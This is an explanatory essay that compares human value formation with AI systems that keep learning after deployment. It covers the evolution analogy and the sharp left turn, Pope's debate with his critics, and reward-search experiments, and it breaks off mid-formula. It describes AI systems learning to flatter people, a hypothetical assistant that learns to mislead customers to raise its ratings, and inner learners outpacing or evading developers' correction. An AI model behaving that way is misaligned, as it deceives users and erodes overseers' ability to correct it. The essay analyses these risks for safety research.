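# Does AI that keeps learning after deployment form its values the way evolved humans do?

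## How human values form in two steps, and how AI models are trained

In AI safety, the evolution analogy compares training an AI model with human evolution. Natural selection favoured only success in passing on genes, but it produced people who care about food, friendship, music and much else, and many of them use contraception. Proponents of the analogy infer that a developer who trains an AI toward one goal may get a system that pursues different ones.

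Critics, including the researcher Quintin Pope, reply that AI training shapes a model's values directly, whereas evolution shaped human values only indirectly. This reply was easiest to accept when every model stopped learning at release, but some AI systems now keep learning while in use. Whether these systems resemble the human case depends on how human values form and on how much of a model its developer has determined before anyone uses it.

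### From a taste for sugar to a love of baking

Natural selection favours gene variants that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. For example, some of our distant ancestors carried variants that made sweet things pleasant to eat. Calories were scarce and ripe fruit had plenty of them, so the animals that sought it out left more descendants, and the variants spread.

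*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why animals evolved a taste for sugar rather than a desire for good nutrition. A desire for nutrition would have needed genes for the concept of health, genes for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and genes that tied this knowledge to appetite. A taste for sugar needed only a link between a sensor on the tongue and an existing reward system, so the animals didn't have to know anything about calories.

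So the genes hold instructions for a brain that learns and for reward circuitry, the inborn brain systems that make experiences such as sweetness, pain and social approval reinforcing. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. The sensor changes what the animal wants to eat next time, but gets no food by itself. Sweetness is therefore a learning signal, meaning something that determines which behaviour or thought learning strengthens.

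The rest happens within one life. Suppose a girl helps her grandmother bake on Sundays, and finds both the sugar in the cake and her grandmother's praise rewarding. Later she takes a cake to school and the other children crowd round. Over the years her brain strengthens the habits and thoughts that led to such rewards. By forty she loves baking for her friends, though none of her genes are specifically about ovens, birthdays or these friends. She will bake something without sugar for a friend who has given it up, and she would rather spend a Saturday on a birthday cake than earn overtime.

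Her love of baking is a value, meaning a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others across many situations. Her belief that the oven runs hot and her skill at folding egg whites are not values, because she could use them for any purpose. An instruction is not a value either, since a hired baker who makes the same cakes on an employer's orders may stop when the orders stop.

Two processes produced this value. An outer process, evolution in her case, set up the learner. Inner learning is what the learner then does itself, in her case over a lifetime. Two-level value formation means that the outer process fixes only dispositions to learn, and that values form later through inner learning. *A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), describes the same nesting in animals, with an outer loop of evolution that runs over generations and an inner loop of learning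 that runs over one animal's life.

Evolution cannot correct what the inner loop produces. The baker's genes were set at conception, and selection can only change which genes are common in later generations. *Adaptation-Executers* notes that overeating became a problem too recently for selection to have changed taste buds much. People sometimes resist their cravings because they know about nutrition, but that knowledge is also learned.

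This account can be overstated. Zador's main thesis is that most animal behaviour is innate. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see them. Humans, though, spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal, and what is innate often provides a basis for learning. A baby is born ready to attend to faces, for example, but has to learn whose they are.

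### Why genes cannot list what to value

Animals have to learn so much partly because the world changes faster than their genes do. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the fruit grows. The genome also has too little room to specify everything, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each letter carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections (synapses) each, or roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. To say where one synapse leads is to pick one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need

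10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome could hold if it held nothing else. Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude.

The size of the gap depends on how it is calculated. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, consider only the cortex and find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how far brains share a common architecture, cites a deliberately low figure of one bit per synapse, which still leaves the genome short by a factor of nearly 17,000. By any of these estimates, the genome is too small to store a complete table of the brain's connections. The opposite is true for a tiny worm such as *C. elegans*. A complete table of the connections between its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome has room for around 200 million.

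Large-brained animals therefore inherit a set of wiring rules. A single rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. Rules can also encode a surprising amount of ability. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and used a far smaller network as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network output the strength of the connection between them. They repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to the result, and used the small one to set the large network's starting connections for the next round. With 322-fold compression, the large network read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, against about 98% for a fully trained network without compression. With 1,038-fold compression it read 79% correctly, where guessing gives 10%. The same inherited connections didn't help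 the network learn to recognise pictures of clothing, and if anything slowed it down.

So a bottleneck does not rule out inborn abilities, or inborn likes and dislikes. Values are harder to build in when they depend on concepts a person has to learn. Sugar always reaches the brain through the same kind of sensor, so a wiring rule can attach reward to it. The concept of a friend, or of nutrition, forms through experience, in connections that presumably differ from one brain to the next. Genes are set before any of that experience, so a wiring rule can't easily specify which connections to reward. Genes can only attach reward to something simpler that tends to accompany the concept, such as a smile or a sweet taste.

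How much of a person's motivation is inborn is still guesswork. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and desires would take millions or billions. The commenter was reluctant to say outright that the genome cannot directly make people fear death.

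### The evolution analogy and its two uses

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the analogy in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published it. He wrote that training a system hard on an exact objective does not make the system adopt that objective and keep pursuing it in new surroundings. His evidence was that humans "don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", although natural selection had favoured nothing else.

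The same year, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* explained the steps in more detail. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, which they could not reason about. Humans later became able to reason about genes, but did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal. They invented condoms, and they object if anyone proposes to replace the pleasure of a good meal with a fitness calculation. An older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, imagines creatures that care only about genetic fitness. They would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing.

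Soares later made two separate claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022). The modest one, which is hard to dispute, is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they want. The ambitious one is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Soares acknowledges that this second claim needs further argument.

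In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala calls it technically incorrect shorthand to say that evolution "optimized humans for fitness". Selection favoured particular gene variants, including those behind our taste for sugar, because of their effects at the time. Fitness measures how strongly selection favoured them and was never a target that evolution missed. If Sotala is right, the human case is weaker evidence that training fails to instil its target, but his argument doesn't affect the observation that values form during a lifetime of learning.

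Yudkowsky and Soares draw a second lesson from evolution, about sudden gains in ability. According to *AGI Ruin*, the gap between human behaviour and genetic fitness opened late. Farming did not cause it, but contraception and other advanced technology later did, arriving in one burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection. Soares adds that humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. They expect an AI's abilities to extend in a similar way to domains far from its training, while the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Soares named this the "sharp left turn", and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews the literature on it.

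The two lessons can apply separately, though they are easy to confuse because contraception is an example of both. An AI system might acquire new values over years of steady learning with no leap in ability, or it might leap in ability and keep the values it got from training. The comparison between learning AI systems and human upbringing is about where values come from, so evidence about sudden leaps does not settle it.

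### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved them. The pretrained network has learned a lot and can continue almost any text, but it does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

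Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Developers use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and keep a consistent character. It can also teach things nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of flattery, which human judges often rewarded. In their supplement, they describe the result as something like a basic drive to flatter users, comparable to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts.

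After training, the developer deploys the model, or releases it for use, and its weights ordinarily stop changing. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that telling a model in a chat that it did well has no effect on its weights. If the model seems to remember a user from last week, it is drawing on notes in a separate database. The article gives two reasons for freezing the weights. The first is that a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It might even forget its safety training, since that training is stored in the same weights as everything else, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out. The second is that if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach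 the model to be racist.

For AI models, the outer process is the developer's training, and it has no bottleneck like the genome. Zador draws this contrast for networks that engineers adapt from one task to another. Most or all of a network's connections carry over to the new task, whereas an animal inherits only what its genes can encode. Every copy of a released model starts with everything its training put into it, while a human child has to learn the skills her parents learned.

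### What can still change after release

Frozen weights leave plenty of room for change elsewhere. Take an AI assistant that handles orders for a bakery. At least five parts of it could change while it works:

- The context is the text in front of the model. If several customers complain during one long session that their cakes came late, the model may start to quote later delivery times. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the text alone. The text can be long: Transformer equates a window of two million tokens, the fragments in which models process text, with about 25 novels.
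- A memory bank holds notes or records from one session to the next, which makes it a form of persistent memory. The assistant might save the fact that a customer's son has a nut allergy and look it up months later. Some banks store arrays of numbers instead of sentences.
- Instructions and surrounding software include the standing orders that the model reads at the start of each session, and the program that decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. A person can rewrite these, and so in some systems can the model.
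- Tools are programs the assistant can run. It might write one for pricing wedding cakes, and every later session could use it.
- The weights can change too, if someone trains the model further on the bakery's records. A cheap method called low-rank adaptation trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone.

Continual learning means any lasting change of this kind during deployment, whether to a model's weights, memory, instructions or tools. Context alone is a borderline case because it usually disappears when the session ends.

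*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay posted on LessWrong, is about language-model agents that carry out tasks and keep what they learn. It distinguishes updates in three ways, each a matter of degree. An update is bounded if it can move the system only so far from the version the developer tested, and unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far. It is readable if a person can see what changed, as with notes in plain English, and unreadable if the change is in weights or other arrays of numbers. It is individual if it affects one running copy, and shared if many copies draw on it. According to the essay, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable.

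Until now, developers' safety work has been the last thing to change a model before people use it, which the essay calls the last-mover advantage. Many methods depend on this. Chan observes in a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that stays the same.

How much control a developer loses when learning continues depends on the developer's reach, which is the ability to see what inner learning does, choose the signal it learns from, and correct or reverse it. Evolution has almost no reach over a human life. It set the baker's inborn rewards before her birth, and natural selection cannot inspect or undo her love of baking. The developer of the bakery assistant may have a good deal of reach. If the assistant learns by writing notes, the developer can read them and delete the bad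 ones. If it learns by changing its weights to please customers, the developer may still be able to restore last month's version, but will find it harder to tell what the assistant has learned since.

Telling whether a system has acquired a value at all also takes some care. The note about the nut allergy records a belief, and faster scheduling is a skill. If the assistant offers everyone a loyalty card because it has a standing instruction to do so, it is following an instruction, and deleting that instruction should end the behaviour. But suppose that after months of work it gives customers slightly misleading delivery times to keep them happy, without being instructed to. If it also misleads people to please them when it works for a florist or answers tax questions, that is a lasting tendency across many situations, and a fair candidate for a value. Researchers would still have to find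 out whether the tendency came from the months at the bakery or from post-training, which had already rewarded flattery.

If an AI system keeps learning after its release, does it form its values during that later learning, outside its developer's control, as people form theirs outside evolution's control?

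## The objection that AI training has one level, and what would undo it

Critics of the evolution analogy reply that training shapes a model's values directly. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that produce its behaviour. This is a good objection, but it relies on facts about training that learning after release could change.

### The genome as source code

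Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, made an early version of the argument in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can learn about the world as broadly as people do.

To make a program that learns to play Pac-Man, engineers write the code for a learner, and training turns that learner into a good player. Byrnes prefers to match the engineers' code with the genome, the training with a person's lifetime of learning, and the finished player with an adult. The engineers then take evolution's place, although they design the learner on purpose. A tempting alternative is to match the training with evolution and the finished player with the human brain.

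Byrnes doubts that developers would leave this design work to an automated search. Search is good at finding programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms use a few simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. A search that imitated evolution would also have to let each candidate learn about the world from scratch before trying another. He guesses that this learning would take an early AGI at least weeks or months. Programmers wouldn't wait decades for the search to make progress when they could look at what went wrong and fix it themselves.

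Byrnes thinks AGI will more likely use online learning, in which one algorithm keeps learning both in training and in use, as people do. For example, a student might read that higher prices usually reduce demand, and then that minimum wages often don't cause unemployment. Her brain reconciles the two in the same way whether she is revising for an exam or, years later, advising a government. He doesn't count online learning as a repeat of evolution, because the algorithm that the engineers designed is still doing the learning. By this reasoning, a released model whose weights keep changing is more like an adult who moves to a new town than like a newborn.

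Byrnes allows one exception, which he calls probably the weakest point in that part of his case. The evolution analogy might hold for a trained network that starts with a broad understanding of the world and can then extend it indefinitely by itself, using methods its programmers don't understand. He thought this unlikely, partly because training does little to favor learning new things if a network can do just as well by already knowing them. He also thought developers would have to solve the hardest problem in AI twice, once in the training algorithm and again inside the network. GPT-3, then a leading language model, could work some things out in context, but its window was too short for its knowledge to keep growing. Context windows are now far longer, and agents can save notes when one fills up, so the exception deserves more attention than it did in 2021.

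Byrnes expected it to be very hard to give an AI the intended goals whether or not the evolution analogy held, so he did not conclude that AI would be safe.

### What evolution hands to each person

Quintin Pope applied the argument to values in 2022. Evolution, he wrote, optimised our learning process and reward circuitry and never optimised our values directly. Suppose we knew everything about the baker's brain at birth, what it finds rewarding, and everything that has happened to her since. We could then work out why she loves baking, and it would not help to be told that natural selection had produced the brain. The other facts screen off evolution, in the language of probability:

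P(values | brain, rewards, environment, evolution) = P(values | brain, rewards, environment)

When human judges prefer one of a model's answers, gradient descent directly updates the weights that produced it, whereas evolution changes genes, which build a newborn that then learns. Pope concluded that a model in training is much more like a person learning than like a species evolving. There is also more evidence about human learning, because billions of people have learned and humans evolved only once. In predicting how an AI's values would relate to its training, he gave roughly 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else. He later shifted much of the weight toward results from machine learning.

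Pope also argued that evolution could not have made people care about genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so they could not vary in how much they cared about it, and selection only works on traits that vary. A language model, by contrast, has usually been trained on a lot of text about honesty and kindness before post-training begins, so its developer can reward behaviour that draws on those concepts.

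The screening-off argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies to any chain of causes. A model's developers, for example, also affect its values only through the data, the algorithm and the other conditions they choose. The human case differs because a genome can pass on much less than a trained model's weights can, so a released model that keeps learning starts from much more than a baby does.

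### Two lives as two training runs

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope objects to a common comparison between human evolution and AI training. In this comparison, evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in the modern world, where they started using contraception and eating too many sweets, much as an AI might behave well in training and badly after release. Pope argues that nobody lived in both environments. A girl born 50,000 years ago and the baker started with similar genes, but each learned from her own surroundings. In his terms they are two training runs, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently.

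A closer human parallel to deployment would be a grown hunter-gatherer who moves to a modern city. She would bring her habits and attachments, and we could see which survived. Even this parallel is imperfect, because her brain would go on learning. Pope notes that people are trained throughout their lives, both by rewards and by errors in predicting what their senses will report.

If he is right, we can learn little from human history about how a frozen model will behave in a new setting. We may be able to learn more from it about a model that learns in use. A developer could install the same assistant in a village bakery and in a company that makes wedding cakes, and let each copy learn from its own customers. After a year the copies would have had different training, and we should expect them to differ.

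### When the reward only tracks the aim

In the comments under his essay, Pope described a machine-learning experiment that would have the same structure as human evolution. A search process trains a population of models, starting from random weights, with a reward function, F. It then scores them on a separate criterion, C, which is what the designer cares about. It adjusts F so that the next population, also starting from random weights, will score higher on C. In humans, F is the reward circuitry plus the brain's drive to predict what comes next, and C is genetic fitness.

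It matters whether F rewards success on C or only things that happened to go with it. If the latter, a new batch of models may learn in surroundings where those things no longer go with success. The models will still learn to get what F rewards, but their scores on C may fall. Sweetness, for example, went with good food until people could buy fizzy drinks.

Animals evolved to find correlates of fitness rewarding because fitness depends on descendants, who arrive long after most of the behaviour that led to them. An animal rewarded only at the birth of its grandchildren would learn almost nothing from that reward. Rewards for eating and sex come much sooner and more often. Engineers also add earlier, more frequent rewards when a goal is distant or rarely reached, a technique called reward shaping.

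The bakery assistant could run into the same problem. Suppose its developer wants honest, useful service (C) and lets it learn from customers' ratings (F). In the trial bakery the vans run on time, so honest delivery estimates get good ratings and the problem doesn't show. Another bakery has an unreliable van, and its customers rate the assistant when they place the order. They give higher ratings for optimistic estimates, so learning from the same F now trains the assistant to mislead them.

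Researchers have since built outer searches that design a reward for an inner learner. Pope did not expect ordinary AI developers to face evolution's mismatch, for two reasons. Developers can reward many things that evolution could not, including an estimate of genetic fitness. And human values must be learnable from shaped rewards, because people did learn them that way. The second reason is less reassuring for a system that learns in use, because people learned their values with human reward circuitry over a human childhood. A deployed assistant might learn from star ratings or sales figures, which a customer, rather than the developer, may have chosen.

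### Three conditions for repeating the human case

Pope's essay is mainly about the sharp left turn, the expected leap in ability that leaves good behaviour behind. To get one for the same reasons that humans did, he argues, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner learner whose training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process has.
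3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from its explosions, because none of them would make the same mistake.

The billions come from a simple calculation. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second, which Pope considers a conservative figure, and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

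2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 × 10⁹

updates, or about 1.2 billion as he puts it, in the time that evolution takes to make one. The figure compares how often the two processes change something and says nothing about how much each change achieves, though Pope thinks a single brain update is probably the more effective too. He offers developers a rough test. Anyone who fears they have built an inner learner like this by accident should look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the outer process does.

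A developer can pause a system every thousand steps, or every ten, and change what it has learned, whereas evolution cannot correct a person during her life.

A leap in ability requires these conditions, but values can drift under weaker ones. Pope explains the gap between our values and genetic fitness more simply, by the two levels of learning and the different surroundings in which each generation learns. An AI system could therefore pick up unintended values from a poor learning signal without a billion-to-one ratio or a sudden leap in ability. The ratio still matters for values, because the larger the share of its learning a system does after deployment, the more of its final character could come from that learning.

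### Whether one level could fail too

A commenter under Pope's essay argued that training can go wrong without two levels, and would expect much the same failure if natural selection had chosen behaviour directly, with no learning in between. Many different motivations fit any set of training examples, just as many curves pass through the same few points on a graph but can be far apart elsewhere. When the examples contain plenty of proxies for the real aim, training will probably settle on a motivation that fails in new situations, unless the algorithm happens to favour the right one. The commenter saw no reason to think that neural network training does.

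Pope replied that selection acting directly on behaviour would be a kind of random search, which is equivalent to gradient descent under some simplifying assumptions. It would therefore be very different from the evolution that produced us. Genes set up a tendency to learn, while weights can specify particular behaviours. The commenter accepted that the two work differently but thought the difference was irrelevant.

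The commenter is more convincing on this narrower point. Post-training changes the weights directly, yet it taught models to flatter people, which nobody intended. Pope's own account of human learning also includes a gap that develops, within one lifetime, between people's values and the rewards they learn from. He imagines a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward but kill someone in their family. Most people would refuse to press it, because they have come to love that relative and don't simply want the reward.

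Pope finds this kind of gap much less alarming than the gap between human values and genetic fitness. What people value is usually closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up with a beloved dog seldom wants a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that great power would change that. This is fairly reassuring if a system's rewards in use are close to what its developer wants. It is less reassuring for the assistant with the unreliable van, because a value closely related to what its ratings reward would be a fondness for telling customers what they want to hear.

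The commenter also thought it would be enough for an inner learner to change faster than corrections arrived, or to find a way to make them ineffective, even if it wasn't entirely free of correction. A developer who reviews the bakery assistant once a year can correct it, but by then it may have been misleading customers for eleven months.

### Mowshowitz's reply, and what counts as evidence

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which prompted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz to publish *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He thought all three conditions were stricter than necessary. He argued that an inner learner has the same effects whether or not anyone created it deliberately. He saw no reason why the ratio had to be in the billions, as long as the inner process was better at the relevant work.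 He also argued that the outer process could intervene constantly and still fail to keep control.

His example of failed control is human culture. Natural selection does limit which cultures spread. Monastic communities, for instance, stayed small. This limit worked better when cultures changed slowly. Now that they can change a great deal within one lifetime, many more people live in cultures that are bad for reproduction.

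Pope answered that Mowshowitz had misread the list. He said it described what would reproduce one particular mechanism, and he had never claimed this was the only way AI could go wrong. That is a fair defence of the essay, but it also means that failing to meet one of the listed conditions doesn't show that a system is safe.

They also disagreed about whether the human case is evidence of anything. Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argued that we would surely then be more optimistic about AI and that, if so, what actually happened should make us at least a little less optimistic.

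Pope replied in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that optimisation processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns, and let E be the fact that human evolution produced one. By Bayes' rule, the odds on G after we learn E are

(odds on G before) × P(E | G) / P(E | not G).

Soares's argument requires P(E | not G) to be close to zero, which would make E strong evidence for G. Pope puts it close to one, because he thinks evolution's two-level structure would have produced E even if G were false. The likelihood ratio is then about one, and E hardly changes the odds of G. A probability of one half would double the odds. The same reasoning applies to the gap between human values and genetic fitness, which Pope also considers an easily predicted result of evolution's two levels.

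Pope thought the imagined world in which humans deliberately maximise their genetic fitness was close to impossible, so he drew no lesson from the fact that we don't live in it. Mowshowitz found that world less strange, but he agreed that if the human outcome was inevitable, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it so. The same approach seems right for AI systems that learn in use. Their resemblance to humans matters only if they share the mechanism that separated human values from genetic fitness.

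Mowshowitz's most useful point for such systems is about the separate training runs. He wrote that if modern humans are fresh systems, then what a system ends up valuing depends on its own learning process, its data and the conditions in which it learns. Developers will keep training new systems on new data, so he did not see why this should reassure anyone. Pope was baffled and asked where else a system's values could come from.

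They can both be right. It is good news that data and conditions determine the outcome when the developer chooses them. But once a system learns in use, some of its data comes from customers, other programs and its own earlier work. Pope himself saw more risk in AIs that keep refining their own training data, because strange feedback loops could shift their values away from ones people can live with. He still thought the risk was manageable because training a model to act a certain way in one situation mostly makes it act similarly in similar situations, he argued, although the longer-term effects of training models on other models' output are harder to predict.

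### How human learning came to last

Pope attributes the human leap in ability to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of what they learn to the next generation. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He gets this figure by dividing his 1.2 billion updates by 10,000, which assumes that a brain update and an evolutionary one carry similar amounts of information.

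Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that other animals also pass on what they learn. Ways around the genetic bottleneck, including teaching, have evolved many times, yet only humans' capabilities grew rapidly. Humans must have crossed some threshold that other animals haven't, and Pope's account doesn't explain what sets it or how high it is.

Pope replied that in other species these channels are full. Each generation gets about the same amount of help from its parents as the last one did. After n generations, the useful information available to such a species is roughly

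gn + k,

where g is what genes gain in each generation and k is a fixed bonus from parental teaching. The bonus raises the line but does not make it any steeper. In humans the bonus itself keeps growing, because each generation adds to what it received. Pope agreed that other things were needed too, such as a habit of paying attention to other members of the species, and said he had not set out to explain why humans in particular succeeded.

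This answers the objection that his account is inconsistent with animal behaviour, but Kulveit's threshold remains unexplained. We therefore can't infer from the human case how much an AI system would have to retain before its learning began to build on itself.

Culture passes on values as well as knowledge. The baker learned to love baking partly from her grandmother, and her nieces may learn it from her if they bake together. Without culture, the values she learned would be lost when she died, however far they had moved from genetic fitness. Culture can keep a value going for centuries and spread it to people unrelated to those who first held it.

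### Five questions for any learning system

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any system that learns after its outer process has set it up, though neither Pope nor his critics drew up this list. Three of them, about the learning signal, the ratio and correction, turn Pope's three conditions into matters of degree. The other two are additions, one about the starting point, because a released model inherits much more than a baby does, and one about accumulation, because learned values can't build up if they soon disappear.

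| Question | What it asks | Answer for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Does the learner begin with the intended values? | No. A baby has some inborn likes and dislikes, but no concept of genetic fitness. |
| Learning signal | Does the signal reward the outer aim, or only things that tend to go with it? | Only things that tend to go with it, such as sweetness and social approval. |
| Ratio of inner to outer learning | How much does the learner change for each change the outer process makes? | About 1.2 billion brain updates per generation, on Pope's assumptions. |
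| Correction | Can the outer process notice unwanted learning and change or reverse it? | Not within a lifetime. Selection acts only on later generations. |
| Accumulation | Does what is learned last, and does later learning build on it? | Yes, for decades in one person and for much longer through culture. |

Evolution has no intentions, so in the human column "intended values" and "outer aim" mean genetic fitness. For an AI system, they mean what its developer wants.

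For humans, the answer about the starting point is the least certain. Byrnes holds that people are born with instincts but no knowledge in the usual sense, while a commenter under Pope's essay thinks the genome plausibly encodes some high-level concepts, such as that of a snake. Even if it does, it surely doesn't encode the concept of genetic fitness. The starting point is also where an AI system is likely to differ most from us. Another commenter pointed out that a language model already contains a representation of human values when it begins a long stretch of reasoning. But a system can represent a value without holding it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

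The five answers affect one another. Even a huge amount of inner learning may do no harm if the signal rewards what the developer wants. A poor signal may have little effect if everything the system learns is erased at the end of the day. Good starting values could last if they lead a system to turn down rewards that conflict with them, as people would turn down Pope's button, but they could also wear away over many small updates.

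Correction may matter most, because a developer who can notice a problem and reverse it can make up for bad answers elsewhere. Pope's confidence relies heavily on developers being able to do this. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes traces part of the wider dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how much they will let them act alone. Supervision takes time and money, so a developer who could check a system every hour may still check it only once a year.

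## Experiments in which an outer search designs the reward

Since 1991, computer scientists have been running small versions of Pope's hypothetical experiment, which is structured like evolution. Their systems resemble the human case more closely than commercial AI systems do. The experimenters also specify the outer search's aim, so they can measure how far the learners' reward departs from it.

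The procedure has an outer loop and an inner one:

1. Propose a reward function, which is a rule for how much reward each situation brings.
2. Create new learners, put each in an environment, and let each learn from that reward for a whole simulated life.
3. Score the lives on the outer aim, such as the amount of food eaten.
4. Revise the reward in the light of the scores, and repeat.

Step 2 is the inner learning. The learners have only the reward to go by and never receive the score.

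### Creatures that inherit their goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman built the classic example in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each creature had two small neural networks, an action network that chose its next move and an evaluation network that rated its situation with a single number. The creature inherited the weights of both networks from its parents. The evaluation network stayed the same for life, but the action network changed with experience. Learning made moves that raised the rating more likely and moves that lowered it less likely.

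The evaluation network therefore served as the creature's reward circuitry, and its habits formed later. Creatures reproduced if they had enough energy and died if they ran out of energy or health, without anyone scoring them.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the rest, but they published no error estimates and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning survived for 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone for 1,015, and those with evolution alone for 837. The populations with evolution alone did worse than those whose weights never changed (905) and those that moved at random (864).

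Evolution and learning together kept populations alive only about 60 steps longer than learning alone. Two thousand steps may be too few for selection to have much effect, but the result is a reason not to credit the inherited goals with all of the success. The form of the creatures' brains mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations that learned without evolving lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural-network populations that both learned and evolved. Every run used the same kind of world, so we can't tell what the creatures would have done if something their evaluation networks rated highly had become harmful.

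### A reward for drinking water that earns no points

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) measured the gap between reward and aim more cleanly in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They replaced evolution with a computer search through thousands of possible rewards.

The learner moves around a six-by-six grid. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners differ from one life to the next. The learner earns a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Water earns no points, but a thirsty learner can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts 10 steps on average.

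The search tried 3,240 reward functions. Each gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst, and each learner lived for 75,000 steps. This reward led to the most fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward that copied fitness would have the same number all the way along each row, because thirst has no direct effect on the points. The best reward instead gives a hungry learner more when it isn't thirsty:

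−0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04 per step.

Over the ten steps that a drink lasts, that comes to about 0.4. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, a gain of 0.51, so a drink is worth slightly less than a meal. (The 1.0 hardly matters. The learner can only be thirsty and not hungry if thirst returns just after it has eaten.)

Every reward that outperformed the best fitness-copying reward penalised thirst, and fitness was highest when the penalty was 0.04. Some rewards gave so much for not being thirsty that the learners kept drinking and ate too rarely.

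The thirst penalty raises the score because it gives feedback early, as an animal's enjoyment of food and sex does. Without the penalty, the learner has to drink, cross the grid and eat many times before its estimates reflect that drinking helps it eat.

The reward stayed fixed throughout each life, and the learner worked out a route between food and water. The corners that held them changed from life to life, so the search could only reward what was useful in every life, not a particular route. In much the same way, genes make sweetness and praise rewarding, and a girl learns about her grandmother's kitchen from experience. A preferred route across one grid, though, is more like a habit than a value.

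### Why the best reward differs from the aim

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put the general point in a formula. The best reward, r*, is the one whose learners achieve the most fitness on average:

r* = arg max over r of E[fitness(h)],

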